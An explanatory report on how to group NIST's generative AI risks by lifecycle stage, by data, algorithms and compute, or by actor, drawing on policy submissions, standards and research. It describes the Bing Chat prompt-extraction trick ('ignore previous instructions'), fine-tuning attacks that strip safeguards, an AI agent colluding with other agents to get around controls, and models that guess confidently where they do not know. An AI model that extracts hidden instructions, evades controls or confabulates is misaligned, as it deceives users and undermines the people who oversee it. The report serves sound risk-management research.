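# How to group generative AI risks so that they can be acted on: by lifecycle stage, by data, algorithms and compute, or by actor

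## The question NIST asked and the twelve risks to be sorted

A risk taxonomy sorts things that can go wrong into categories by some rule. The rule matters in practice because it determines which risks a reader sees together, and therefore which remedies come to mind. In April 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a draft that listed twelve risks of generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images, sound or video. NIST asked for public comment on several topics, including sorting the risks further.

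The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, had made the practical case for such lists two months earlier. CDT (2024) argued that an organisation that defines its risks in advance is less likely to overlook the obvious ones and can decide early which safeguards must be in place before a system is used. If each known risk leads to a "menu" of remedies, staff can spend their time on whatever is new about the system. CDT granted that nobody can define every risk in advance.

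A list of risks without categories is only partly useful to someone who has to act on them. If a hospital buys a chatbot to summarise patient records, its manager can learn from the list that such systems sometimes confidently state falsehoods. The company that trained the model could try to make it more accurate, the firm that sold the chatbot could check each summary against the record, and the hospital could require doctors to read the original before they prescribe. But the manager can't learn from the list which of these to ask for, or whether to deal with this risk before the other eleven.

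### How the draft came about

The list of twelve risks began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, to produce a generative AI companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023. NIST published a request for information in December 2023 and also ran an open working group. On 29 April 2024 it posted a draft of the companion, NIST AI 600-1, known as the Generative AI Profile, with three other drafts on related subjects. In its formal notice, NIST (2024) gave the public until 2 June to comment. NIST's online list of submissions on the Profile has about eighty entries, from Amazon and OpenAI to private individuals.

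The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation in Oxford, responded to NIST's request for feedback on "sorting or categorizing the risk list". Its submission, *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024), proposes three ways to sort the risks. Its tables use the draft's name and number for each risk.

### The twelve risks

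The draft's definitions, which Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles* (2024) reproduces, come to the following. The examples are illustrations.

1. CBRN Information is easier access to harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as when a person with no scientific training gets a chatbot to explain specialist papers on a dangerous pathogen.
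2. Confabulation, which most people call hallucination, is false content stated with confidence, such as a drug allergy that appears in the summary of a patient's record and nowhere in the record.
3. Dangerous or Violent Recommendations covers threatening or radicalising content and advice to commit crimes or self-harm, as when a chatbot encourages a distressed user to stop eating.
4. Data Privacy is the leaking of personal or other sensitive data, or the unmasking of people in data that was meant to be anonymous: a stranger types in a name and gets back a home address.
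5. Environmental is damage to ecosystems from the resources that go into training models, for example the water that a data centre draws from a dry region.
6. Human-AI Configuration is a mixed group of troubles between people and systems, including over-reliance, unwarranted distrust, emotional attachment and deceptive behaviour by the system; a benefits officer who approves whatever the software suggests is a plain case.
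7. Information Integrity is the cheap production and spread of content that blurs fact and opinion, up to organised disinformation, such as a fake local news site that fills up with generated articles before a council election.
8. Information Security has two halves: models make attacks easier, as when a fraudster uses one to write a convincing email from a bank, and models are themselves targets, as when a thief copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves).
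9. Intellectual Property is the unauthorised reproduction of protected material or the exposure of trade secrets, as when a T-shirt seller generates a famous cartoon character.
10. Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content is chiefly sexual imagery of children and of adults who did not consent, for instance a fake nude that someone makes from a colleague's holiday photograph.
11. Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization takes in hate speech, stereotypes, poorer performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that grow too alike; an assistant may give sound tax advice in English and bad advice in Swahili.
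12. Value Chain and Component Integration is the use of outside parts that nobody can trace or has properly vetted, as when a shop's chatbot runs on a model whose training data came from an unknown source.

The twelve risks are listed alphabetically, so a risk's number doesn't indicate how serious it is or which other risks it resembles. NIST explained in the final Profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (July 2024), that it had labelled each risk by its outcome, its object or its source. Data privacy, for example, is something that can be harmed, while confabulation is something a model does. A leaked medical file can therefore belong under Data Privacy because of what was lost and under Information Security because of how it got out, and any rule for sorting the twelve has to account for this overlap.

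Four names changed between the draft and the final Profile. CBRN Information became CBRN Information or Capabilities. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024) had asked for the word "capabilities" because a laboratory robot able to make a pathogen from scratch would be dangerous even if it gave no one information. Dangerous or Violent Recommendations became Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content and took in the hateful and stereotyping material from the draft's risk 11. The rest of risk 11 became Harmful Bias or Homogenization, which moved up to sixth in the alphabetical list, so the draft's risks 6 to 10 became risks 7 to 11. Environmental became Environmental Impacts.

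NIST also changed some of the definitions, which matters more for sorting than the changes to the names. The draft tied environmental harm to training a model, but NIST later wrote "training or operating", so the risk now belongs to two lifecycle stages. NIST also narrowed Human-AI Configuration to the ways people misjudge or depend on a system, removing deceptive behaviour and deliberate misuse. Anyone who applies the GovAI tables to the final Profile has to allow for both changes.

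### Why the list was hard to act on

Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, a law firm's summary, put the number of possible actions in the draft at more than 400. NIST arranged them under the four functions of the parent framework (govern, map, measure and manage) and tagged them with the risks they address. The instruction to disclose the use of generative AI to end users, for example, was tagged Human-AI Configuration. Someone who started from a risk therefore had to search four sets of tables for its tag, and the tagging was patchy. M3AAWG's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1*, from an industry association that fights online abuse, pointed out that many actions had no link to any of the twelve risks. Murray and colleagues found one action tagged "Unknowns" and another, a regular review of techniques for tracing where content came from, that was tagged Information Integrity but should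 also have been tagged Intellectual Property.

It was also unclear who should act. The main distinction is between the developer, which builds a model, and the deployer, which uses it in a product or service. In the hospital's case, the company that trained the model is the developer and the hospital is a deployer. SIIA (2024), the trade association of the software and information industry, observed that NIST had named the relevant actors below each table of actions but had defined them by their task rather than their place in the supply chain. "Governance and Oversight", for instance, covers organisations that design, develop and deploy systems. Yet a system's designer can hardly monitor what happens after release, and a deployer that bought its model cannot document where the training data came from. NIST had conceded in the draft that not every action suits every actor, but M3AAWG complained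 that the draft gave little guidance on which actions suit which actors.

NIST marked some parts of the tables "foundational", meaning the minimum that an organisation should do. SIIA counted over 315 actions with that mark, too many to show an organisation what to do first. Murray and colleagues traced the problem to NIST's decision to mark whole subcategories of the framework rather than individual actions. Most subcategories had the mark, so every action inside them became foundational. The Profile is voluntary, but SIIA's members include the developers and deployers it addresses, and they had an obvious interest in a shorter list. GovAI reached much the same view without having that interest.

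Without a ranking, organisations may follow their own incentives. Garcia (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, a submission from an advocacy group, expected them to prioritise intellectual property. Copyright and trademark law provide for statutory damages, so a company can estimate its liability, and rights holders can sue. Much of the rest of the list is left to voluntary practice, and the harm from biased output or false information falls largely on people outside the company. Garcia added that too much caution about copyright could make other risks worse, because a model trained on a narrower range of text may represent fewer points of view. Garcia reasoned from incentives and had no data on what companies did, but this is a plausible account of how a manager would work through twelve unranked risks.

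A flat list like the draft's can also hide how many of its actions apply to the same stage of the lifecycle. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that four of the draft's actions on CBRN information all dealt with the contents of training data. It also asked for measures during training, at deployment and afterwards.

### GovAI's answer

Murray and colleagues proposed one criterion for any sorting, that the categories should make the list "as actionable as possible", above all for mitigation. A mitigation is an action that keeps a risk at an acceptable level by making the harm less likely or less severe. A category is actionable to the extent that a given reader can learn from it who can do what about a risk, and when.

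GovAI reasons that mitigation is "arguably" the most important part of risk management, so the categories should serve it. EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation, instead wanted NIST to start from who suffers harm and how, and SIIA wanted the risks placed under the qualities of trustworthy AI that the parent framework already names. These schemes may suit a regulator who compares harms or a company that already reports under the framework. GovAI's criterion is better for an organisation that has to decide what to do next. The Johns Hopkins center applied the same logic on a smaller scale when it asked NIST to separate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because the actions against each are "quite distinct".

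The criterion depends on what counts as a risk. NIST uses the word for a combined measure of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. Its twelve entries are headings for kinds of event, and an organisation would still have to estimate both quantities for each. Murray and colleagues use a narrower test, under which a risk is a source of hazard that can lead to harm directly, without passing through another risk. Value Chain and Component Integration fails this test because uncleaned training data, for example, harms nobody until it makes a model more biased or more prone to leaks. Such data is a risk driver, a condition that worsens other risks. The submission suggests listing drivers separately, but its three tables still include Value Chain and Component Integration among the risks.

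The risk owner is the person ultimately accountable for seeing that a risk is managed, though others may carry out the mitigation. At the hospital, the owner might be the medical director, while the software supplier adds the check and the doctors do the reading. Overlapping categories make ownership harder to assign, because two people may each assume the other is handling the risk.

The submission covers only what developers and deployers can address in producing AI systems and making them available, though it acknowledges that users and the rest of society also cause and reduce these risks. It also proposes six additions to the list, including job losses from automation and loss of human control over AI, but leaves them out of the three groupings.

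They offered three groupings because they expected different ones to help different readers. They suggest that a developer might get most from grouping by lifecycle stage, and a provider of compute (the computing power used to train and run models) from grouping by inputs. The second example doesn't fit the declared scope well, since a company that rents out computing power may neither build nor deploy a model. NIST in the end left further sorting to each organisation, with one possible scheme in a footnote.

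The first grouping sorts risks by lifecycle stage, from design and training, through release and use, to the longer period in which a system spreads through society. The second sorts them by the AI triad, the three main inputs to training a model: data, algorithms and compute. The third sorts them by who contributes to the harm: malicious users, users without harmful aims, and the suppliers, developers and others in the surrounding ecosystem.

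GovAI's criterion implies three tests for each grouping. Each of the twelve risks must fit a category without losing half of its content, which is already doubtful for an entry like Information Security. The category must also point to a measure that would reduce the risk, and to someone who can take that measure, who may not be the party that caused the problem. For example, a hospital can make its doctors check a summary, but it cannot retrain the model that wrote it.

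## Grouping by stage of development and use

A generative AI model goes through much the same steps whoever makes it. The developer collects data, trains the model, tests it and releases it. Other firms then build products on it, and if enough people use those products, the model may change how a whole profession works. Grouping risks by the step at which they arise lets readers who know a project's current step see which risks need attention now and which can wait.

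GovAI's three stages come from *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a paper written for British policymakers by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR). The paper calls the routes to harm "risk pathways" and places each one at the stage where it may occur.

Four pathways are listed under design, training and testing. Training data may include personal information from people who had no chance to object. Weak security may let outsiders steal a model or reconstruct parts of its training data. Training uses a lot of energy, mainly because developers train and retrain models many times. A model may also acquire dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or deception, and no known method ensures that it will do exactly what its designer intends.

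The deployment and usage stage covers accidents and careless deployment, malicious use, and moving a system to a setting that tolerates fewer errors. The longer-term deployment and diffusion stage covers effects on society: lost or worse jobs, entrenched discrimination, weaker public access to reliable information, international instability, and the concentration of wealth and power. These harms can occur even if no system fails and nobody misuses one, because AI also changes incentives and the balance of power.

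### The case for acting early

Janjeva and colleagues argue that policy works best when it intervenes "at the point in the lifecycle where risk first arises". A fault that a developer leaves in a model reaches everyone who builds on it, and faults can compound. For instance, a model that is good at deceiving people becomes a better tool for fraudsters once it is public. Faults also get harder to repair over time. Lindy Cameron, then head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that developers would struggle to retrofit security to such large and complex models. A measure aimed at the source can also be narrow, so it need not hinder harmless uses of the same technology.

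Their examples give this some support. After Microsoft launched its Bing Chat assistant, researchers got it to reveal its developers' hidden instructions by telling it to ignore its previous instructions and write out the text above. A patch stopped that trick, but researchers kept finding others. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, gave detailed advice on committing a robbery although its developers had tuned it to be harmless. Researchers suspected that the tuning examples had included too few harmful questions. If so, the developer could fix this by adding more, whereas a deployer could only filter the answers. But that explanation was a hypothesis, and the Bing case shows that late repairs are hard without showing that earlier ones would have worked.

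The argument for early action matters most for general-purpose models. A regulator can write rules for software that reads X-rays because its purpose is known, but nobody can list in advance what people will do with a model that can write about anything. Janjeva and colleagues conclude that if such models keep improving quickly, rules for each sector won't be enough, and governments will also need measures for how developers train and first release them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from a unit of NIST, states that the initial developer knows most about a model's design and can reduce its risks across many later uses at once.

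Early action still can't cover every risk, because some risks depend on where a system is later used. An algorithm that chooses online advertisements doesn't have to be very accurate, since a poor choice means at worst that someone ignores an advert. A similar algorithm that allocates public services could deny a person care. Janjeva and colleagues cite concerns about Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which used machine learning to predict which new benefit claims were likely to be fraudulent or incorrect. A developer can't find this kind of risk in the laboratory, so Janjeva and colleagues want measures at every stage.

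Janjeva and colleagues rank approaches from most to least preferred in a mitigation hierarchy, an idea from environmental impact assessment. The main goal is to prevent harm as early as possible, and resilience limits the damage from harm that isn't prevented. For the training stage, they propose reports to government on a model's compute and datasets, outside audits, and perhaps licences for developers. For deployment, they suggest shared records of incidents, rewards for outsiders who find faults, and a ban on autonomous agents in functions such as power supply. For longer-term diffusion, they propose statistics on job losses, coordinated watermarks for generated content, and training for officials. The training and deployment proposals mostly bind companies, while those for longer-term diffusion are mostly tasks for governments.

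### How GovAI sorts the twelve risks

Murray and colleagues applied the three stages to NIST's draft list, with this result:

| Stage | Risks, with their numbers in the draft Profile |
|---|---|
| Design, training and testing | Data Privacy (4); Environmental (5); Intellectual Property (9); Value Chain and Component Integration (12) |
| Deployment and usage | CBRN Information (1); Confabulation (2); Dangerous or Violent Recommendations (3); Information Security (8); Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content (10) |
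| Longer-term deployment and diffusion | Human-AI Configuration (6); Information Integrity (7); Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization (11) |

They claim that this grouping leaves the mitigating actions "clearly separated chronologically". A developer could use the table as a timetable. Before training, it would check where its data came from, whether it is allowed to use that data, and how much electricity and water the work will take. Before release, it would test whether the model invents facts or helps people make weapons. After release, it would look for effects that testing single answers can't reveal, such as thousands of users relying on one system for the same judgement.

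The table is less useful to a deployer. The hospital in the earlier example gets involved at deployment, after training is over. It can still use the first row to question its supplier before signing the contract, for example about whether the model was trained on real patients' files.

The row for longer-term diffusion is the hardest to use. Janjeva and colleagues meant that stage for changes that may not come from any single system, and most of their measures for it are for governments to take. GovAI, however, lists only risks that developers and deployers can address. Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization is in that row, so anyone who used the table as a timetable would start on bias last. But a developer can test whether a model gives worse tax advice in Swahili than in English before anyone uses it. GovAI and CETaS also place some risks at different stages, including information security,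 which CETaS discusses mainly under training.

### Seven stages with measures for each

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Silicon Valley think tank, divided the lifecycle more finely, into seven stages, in *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (Kangeter, 2024). Kangeter argued that a mitigation has to fit one particular stage to be effective. Technical measures change the system itself. Policy measures give developers reasons to adopt the technical ones, and can also protect and educate users.

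IST then filled in the stages for one kind of risk, malicious use, which includes fraud, attacks on democratic processes, human rights abuses, disruption of critical infrastructure, and conflict between states.

| Stage | Technical measures | Policy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and preprocessing | Find and remove suspicious data; use privacy-preserving methods such as federated learning, which trains a model without pooling the data in one place | Require large labs to disclose where their datasets came from |
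| Model architecture (choice of algorithms and structure) | Use the same privacy-preserving methods | Hold roundtables to spread good practice; set security standards for leading labs; fund joint work on secure development; protect and reward whistleblowers |
| Model training and evaluation | Red-team the model, which means simulating attacks and misuse | Require security audits and penetration tests; pay people who find bugs; protect and reward whistleblowers |
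| Model deployment (putting the model into service) | Monitor continuously for intrusion and misuse; build anomaly detection into the architecture | Protect and reward whistleblowers |
| Model application (building software on the model) | Restrict what app developers may use the model for; red-team the application | Require human oversight, especially in high-risk uses |
| User interaction (design of interfaces) | None | Prosecute people who use AI to commit crimes, under existing law |
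| Ongoing monitoring and maintenance | Monitor continuously for intrusion and misuse | Set up channels for reporting misuse; publicise them; protect the people who report; review the channels regularly |

This is easier to act on than GovAI's table because each stage comes with measures to take. It also makes gaps easy to see. The user interaction stage consists of designing interfaces, but IST's only measure there is to prosecute offenders, which doesn't help a designer. Kangeter accepted that some stages might have no good measures and advised against filling them with token ones. The gap probably results from IST's choice of risk. An interface can do little to stop a determined fraudster, but it can help considerably with confabulation or over-reliance, for example by showing the source next to each statement. A developer would need to fill in the seven stages again for each other risk.

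### Why open models call for early measures

Kangeter's argument for stages is most persuasive for open models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a fraudster's access. Once a company publishes the weights, people can run and alter the model on their own machines, so the company can't withdraw access and restrictions on use are hard to enforce. Several of the measures for application and monitoring then become much less effective.

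Kangeter therefore recommends that developers of open models concentrate on upstream (pre-release) measures, such as careful data collection, compulsory red teaming, and openness about how they built the model. The misuse itself still happens downstream, at or after release, and Kangeter explicitly separates the stage of a risk from the stage of its mitigation.

This establishes where the developer's control ends, but it is less certain whether upstream measures survive past that point. Kangeter concedes that malicious actors can fine-tune an open model, or train it further on data they choose, and may do so to remove its safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute described safeguards against misuse as often brittle, since a model trained to decline harmful requests will often comply when someone rewords them. Removing dangerous material from the training data should hold up better than teaching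 a model to refuse, because the model then has less to reveal. But a skilled attacker could train the material back in, and Kangeter gives no experimental comparison of the two approaches.

The decision to release a model's weights deserves a careful check because nobody can reverse it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, reports that safety practices differ widely between developers and between jurisdictions, and that there is no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of release, with openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Grouping risks by stage suits such a rule because the rule applies at one identifiable moment.

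### Schedules, release checks and teams

The main practical advantage of this grouping is that organisations already plan their work in stages. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft shows how a developer might order the work. Before training, the developer lists who might misuse the model and how, estimates the likelihood and impact of each kind of misuse, and plans safeguards. The developer measures the model's capabilities during and after training, then bases the decision to deploy on whether the safeguards are good enough.

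Checks between stages also give the developer a reason to stop. If a model's safety depends on keeping its weights secret, the draft advises the developer to build it only after dealing adequately with the risk of theft, and to adjust or halt development if that risk rises. In a flat list of twelve risks, theft of weights is half of one entry, with no indication of when to address it.

Stages also correspond roughly to teams. The people who collect data are rarely the people who design the interface or answer complaints, so a manager can give each team its part of the list. In its *Response to the RFC*, a comment on the first version of NIST's guide, the AI policy think tank IAPS recommended going further and rearranging all of the guide's objectives to follow a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident.

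ETSI, a European standards organisation, organised its security standard EN 304 223 by stage. ETSI first issued it as a technical specification, and it became a full European Standard after consultation through the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries. The final text is dated December 2025. ETSI's article *A world first* (May 2026) presents it as the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the entire AI lifecycle.

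The standard has 13 principles in five stages. The September 2025 draft, which accompanies the listing for ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), distributes them as follows:

- Design has four principles: raising awareness of threats, designing for security as well as performance, evaluating threats, and enabling human responsibility.
- Development has five, on tracking assets, securing infrastructure, securing the supply chain, documenting data, models and prompts, and testing.
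- Deployment has one, on communication with end users and other affected people.
- Maintenance has two, on regular updates and on monitoring the system's behaviour.
- End of life has one, on the proper disposal of data and models.

Nine of the 13 principles come before deployment, much as Janjeva and colleagues would want. ETSI also indicates who in the supply chain is primarily responsible for each principle, so readers can see who should act as well as when.

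Neither GovAI's three stages nor IST's seven includes a stage for retiring a system. A company that retires a chatbot still holds the model and perhaps years of customers' conversations, and the team that ran the service may have moved on. A separate disposal stage makes it more likely that someone will be assigned to delete the model and the conversations.

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre uses the same five phases in its guidance for public bodies, including small ones without AI security specialists. The guidance, NCSC-IE (2026), draws mainly on EN 304 223 and arranges seven principles across the phases. Its use of the phases suggests that they are convenient, but doesn't show that they reduce successful attacks. EN 304 223 also covers only security, and not risks such as confabulation or environmental damage, so it doesn't show that one set of stages can organise measures against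 all twelve of NIST's risks.

### Fine-tuning, updates and use before release

Grouping by stage works best for a model that one company trains once, releases once and does not change afterwards. Suppose instead that a law firm fine-tunes a released model on old client files. The law firm is training a model, but for the original developer this happens after release, and Kangeter counts measures against third-party fine-tuning as downstream. Data Privacy, which GovAI puts under design, training and testing, becomes a concern again because the firm is training on a different set of confidential data. If the firm regards itself as only a deployer, it may check just the deployment row and miss this risk.

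The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft sensibly recommends that a firm adapting a model start from the original developer's information and then, if necessary, review the full set of practices, because systems may inherit misuse risks from the underlying model. In effect, the firm restarts the lifecycle for the part of the system it has changed. A stage therefore has to be defined for a particular actor as well as for a model.

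Continual updates cause a similar difficulty. If the supplier of the hospital's chatbot replaces the underlying model every few weeks, one version is in use while the next is in training. The hospital's check at purchase then doesn't cover the model that now writes its summaries. ETSI puts updates under maintenance and IST puts them under ongoing monitoring, but an update that changes the weights is a form of training and can bring back risks from any earlier stage. GovAI's clear separation in time holds for a single version. For a service that keeps changing, it is safer to tie checks to changes than to the date of first release, so that the model is evaluated again whenever its weights change. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft similarly calls for a plan that covers later improvements to the model and for tests when someone integrates it into a product.

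Use inside a company before release is harder to assign to a stage. A developer may let its engineers use a new model for months before any customer sees it. During that time, someone could steal the weights, and the engineers could come to trust faulty code. Kangeter defines deployment as putting a model where end users or other systems can reach it, which would include this internal use. But if a company takes deployment to mean public release, all its "pre-deployment" checks could come after months of real use.

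The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft covers part of the gap by recommending protection against theft and malicious insiders, which may apply at every stage. *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), a response to that draft by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), raised the possibility that the model itself could be the insider threat. An AI agent with authorised access might drift from its intended task or collude with other agents to get around controls. IST called research on this underdeveloped and suggested addressing it under monitoring and response to misuse. In IST's own framework, monitoring is the last of seven stages and concerns deployed models. But a developer whose agents already work on its internal systems would need that monitoring well before release.

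### Whether finer stages solve the problem

IST's comments also criticised the draft's lifecycle model, which came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The model's stages overlap and are "not necessarily sequential". The U.S. AI Safety Institute had drawn these stages in a circle around its seven objectives, and noted that planning, protection and disclosure may apply at every stage. IST objected that the OECD's stages don't fully describe how people develop and use AI, and that the overlaps might make it harder to aim a measure at the most relevant stage. It recommended its own seven stages instead.

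The complaint about overlap is fair, because if testing could belong to either of two stages, each team may leave it to the other. Finer stages also separate work that different groups may do. GovAI puts design, training and testing in a single stage, although one group may gather the data months before another red-teams the model. IST splits deployment and usage into putting the model into service, building an application and designing the user's interaction with it, jobs that three different companies may do.

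But dividing the process into finer stages doesn't make it sequential. Four measures account for nine of the 24 entries in IST's tables. Whistleblower protection appears at three stages, while red teaming, continuous monitoring and privacy-preserving methods each appear at two. IST also lists building anomaly detection into the model's architecture under deployment, although a developer would have to do this earlier. And the final stage includes updating the model, which can lead back to collecting data. The boundaries are also partly a matter of convention. ETSI treats design and development as two stages, but notes that both correspond to a single stage in an international standard on AI terminology.

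The OECD's loose description is probably closer to how developers work, but IST's sequence better suits a project manager. An organisation can use the sequence if it also keeps a separate list of measures that apply throughout, such as security and whistleblower protection, and decides in advance which changes send a system back to an earlier stage. The law firm that fine-tunes a model on client files would then start at data collection, as the original developer did.

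## Grouping by data, algorithms and compute

GovAI's second grouping sorts risks by whether they arise from the data, algorithms or compute used in training. The law firm that fine-tunes a model on client files, for example, gets the training method and nearly all the computing from the original developer, so what it adds to the model's risks comes mostly from the files.

The inputs are data, algorithms and compute, known as the AI triad. Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described the triad for policymakers in the 2020 paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." His example was GPT-3, an early text generator from OpenAI. Its engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them to about 540 gigabytes of text.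 They designed an algorithm with about 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, that learned to predict the next word. Then they ran it for days on high-performance computers.

Buchanan wanted national security officials to understand where AI's power comes from. In CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, he complained that policy debates gave data and algorithms plenty of attention but treated computing power as a "boring commodity". He used the triad to explain what makes a system capable, and Murray and colleagues adapted it to explain where a system's risks come from. Their adaptation works only if acting on the input that produces a harm is a good way to prevent it.

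### GovAI's second table

Seven of GovAI's placements show how the rule works:

| Input | Risks, with their numbers in the draft Profile |
|---|---|
| Data | Data Privacy (4); Intellectual Property (9); Value Chain and Component Integration (12) |
| Algorithms | Confabulation (2); Dangerous or Violent Recommendations (3); Human-AI Configuration (6) |
| Compute | Environmental (5) |

According to Murray and colleagues, the advantage of this grouping is that it clearly separates mitigating actions by type of input. Each input has its own suppliers, experts and controls. Data comes from publishers, websites, users and paid annotators, and developers control it through licences, consent and filtering. Researchers develop the algorithms and can change which behaviour training rewards. Compute comes from chip makers and data centres, and engineers can measure it in hours of chip time or electricity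 used.

A company that rents out data-centre capacity can therefore find environmental damage in the compute row and go straight to the measures it can take, such as using cleaner power or siting new buildings away from dry regions. In GovAI's lifecycle table, the same risk is in a row with privacy and intellectual property, which such a company can do very little about.

The data row is also convenient for lawyers. If a developer trains a model on a photographer's pictures without permission, or on patients' files, the remedy begins with a record of what is in the dataset and who agreed to its use. Value Chain and Component Integration fits the data row less well, because it covers unvetted software and models trained by someone else as well as training data of unknown origin.

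### What filtering training data can remove

The most direct way to control data is to remove documents before a model is trained on them. This is hard because a training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, and running a sophisticated classifier on each one would take a lot of compute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a method that uses less compute to filter out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

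To build their filter, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. A text search then looked for these terms in the training data, and any document with fewer than two of them stayed in. About 92% of the documents passed. A small classifier then estimated whether each remaining document was about the dangerous subject, so that a harmless article that only mentioned pathogens could stay. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything the search had caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase.

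They then trained several models from scratch, with and without filtering. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where chance was 25%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

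The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It soon failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Kangeter's argument for early measures on open models lacked this comparison between filtering data and adding safeguards later, and the results favour acting on the data.

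An attacker could overcome the protection with enough fine-tuning. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get. The collection they used, together with its tests, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than this harmless substitute. They didn't measure how much material an attacker would need.

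A filtered model can also still use information supplied later. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model's help. However, many systems now search the web themselves.

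Filtering may also work for only some kinds of risk, and this limit matters more for sorting them. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to talk into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. If that is right, a data measure suits information about pathogens but not most of what NIST calls Dangerous or Violent Recommendations, and GovAI was right to put those under algorithms. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and O'Brien and colleagues' experiments used only small models and one area of biology.

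Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, applied the same idea to a far larger model in October 2026. It was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and did not want an open model to advance what attackers can do. It removed material related to cyberattacks from both the training text and the exercises for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. It kept general coding, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a news report. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test of how well models exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version and 33.3% for the previous model, K3.

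The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later reported that the released model matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated computer networks.

Hacking skills are probably harder to filter out of training data than facts about pathogens, because they draw heavily on ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove. A model that can find a bug to fix it can often find one to exploit it. Control over data can therefore reduce the Information Security risk, but most of the reduction has to come from other controls.

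### Why models guess

Confabulation is the best test of the algorithms category because researchers have a fairly exact account of its causes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace it to both main phases of training. In pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text, and in post-training, the developer adjusts it to give useful answers.

Their argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose half the statements in a test are true and half are plausible but false, with each of the N false statements equally likely to appear. A model's own probabilities can serve as its answers, with a statement counted as "true" if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/N, and "false" otherwise. Each false statement makes up 1/(2N) of the test. If the model wrongly labels one "true", it must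 produce that statement with a probability above 1/N, which is more than twice as much. The model's rate of false output is therefore at least about twice its error rate on the test. The exact result subtracts two corrections. One is the ratio of true to false statements, which is small for something like birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong for each right one. The other measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and it is usually small after pretraining.

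A model will state falsehoods about anything it can't learn to recognise, even if every sentence in its training data is true. For example, no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so the model has to have seen the date. The share of facts that appear only once in the data is a standard estimate of the share that never appears. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

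A model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that models usually guess instead because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests therefore also train it to guess.

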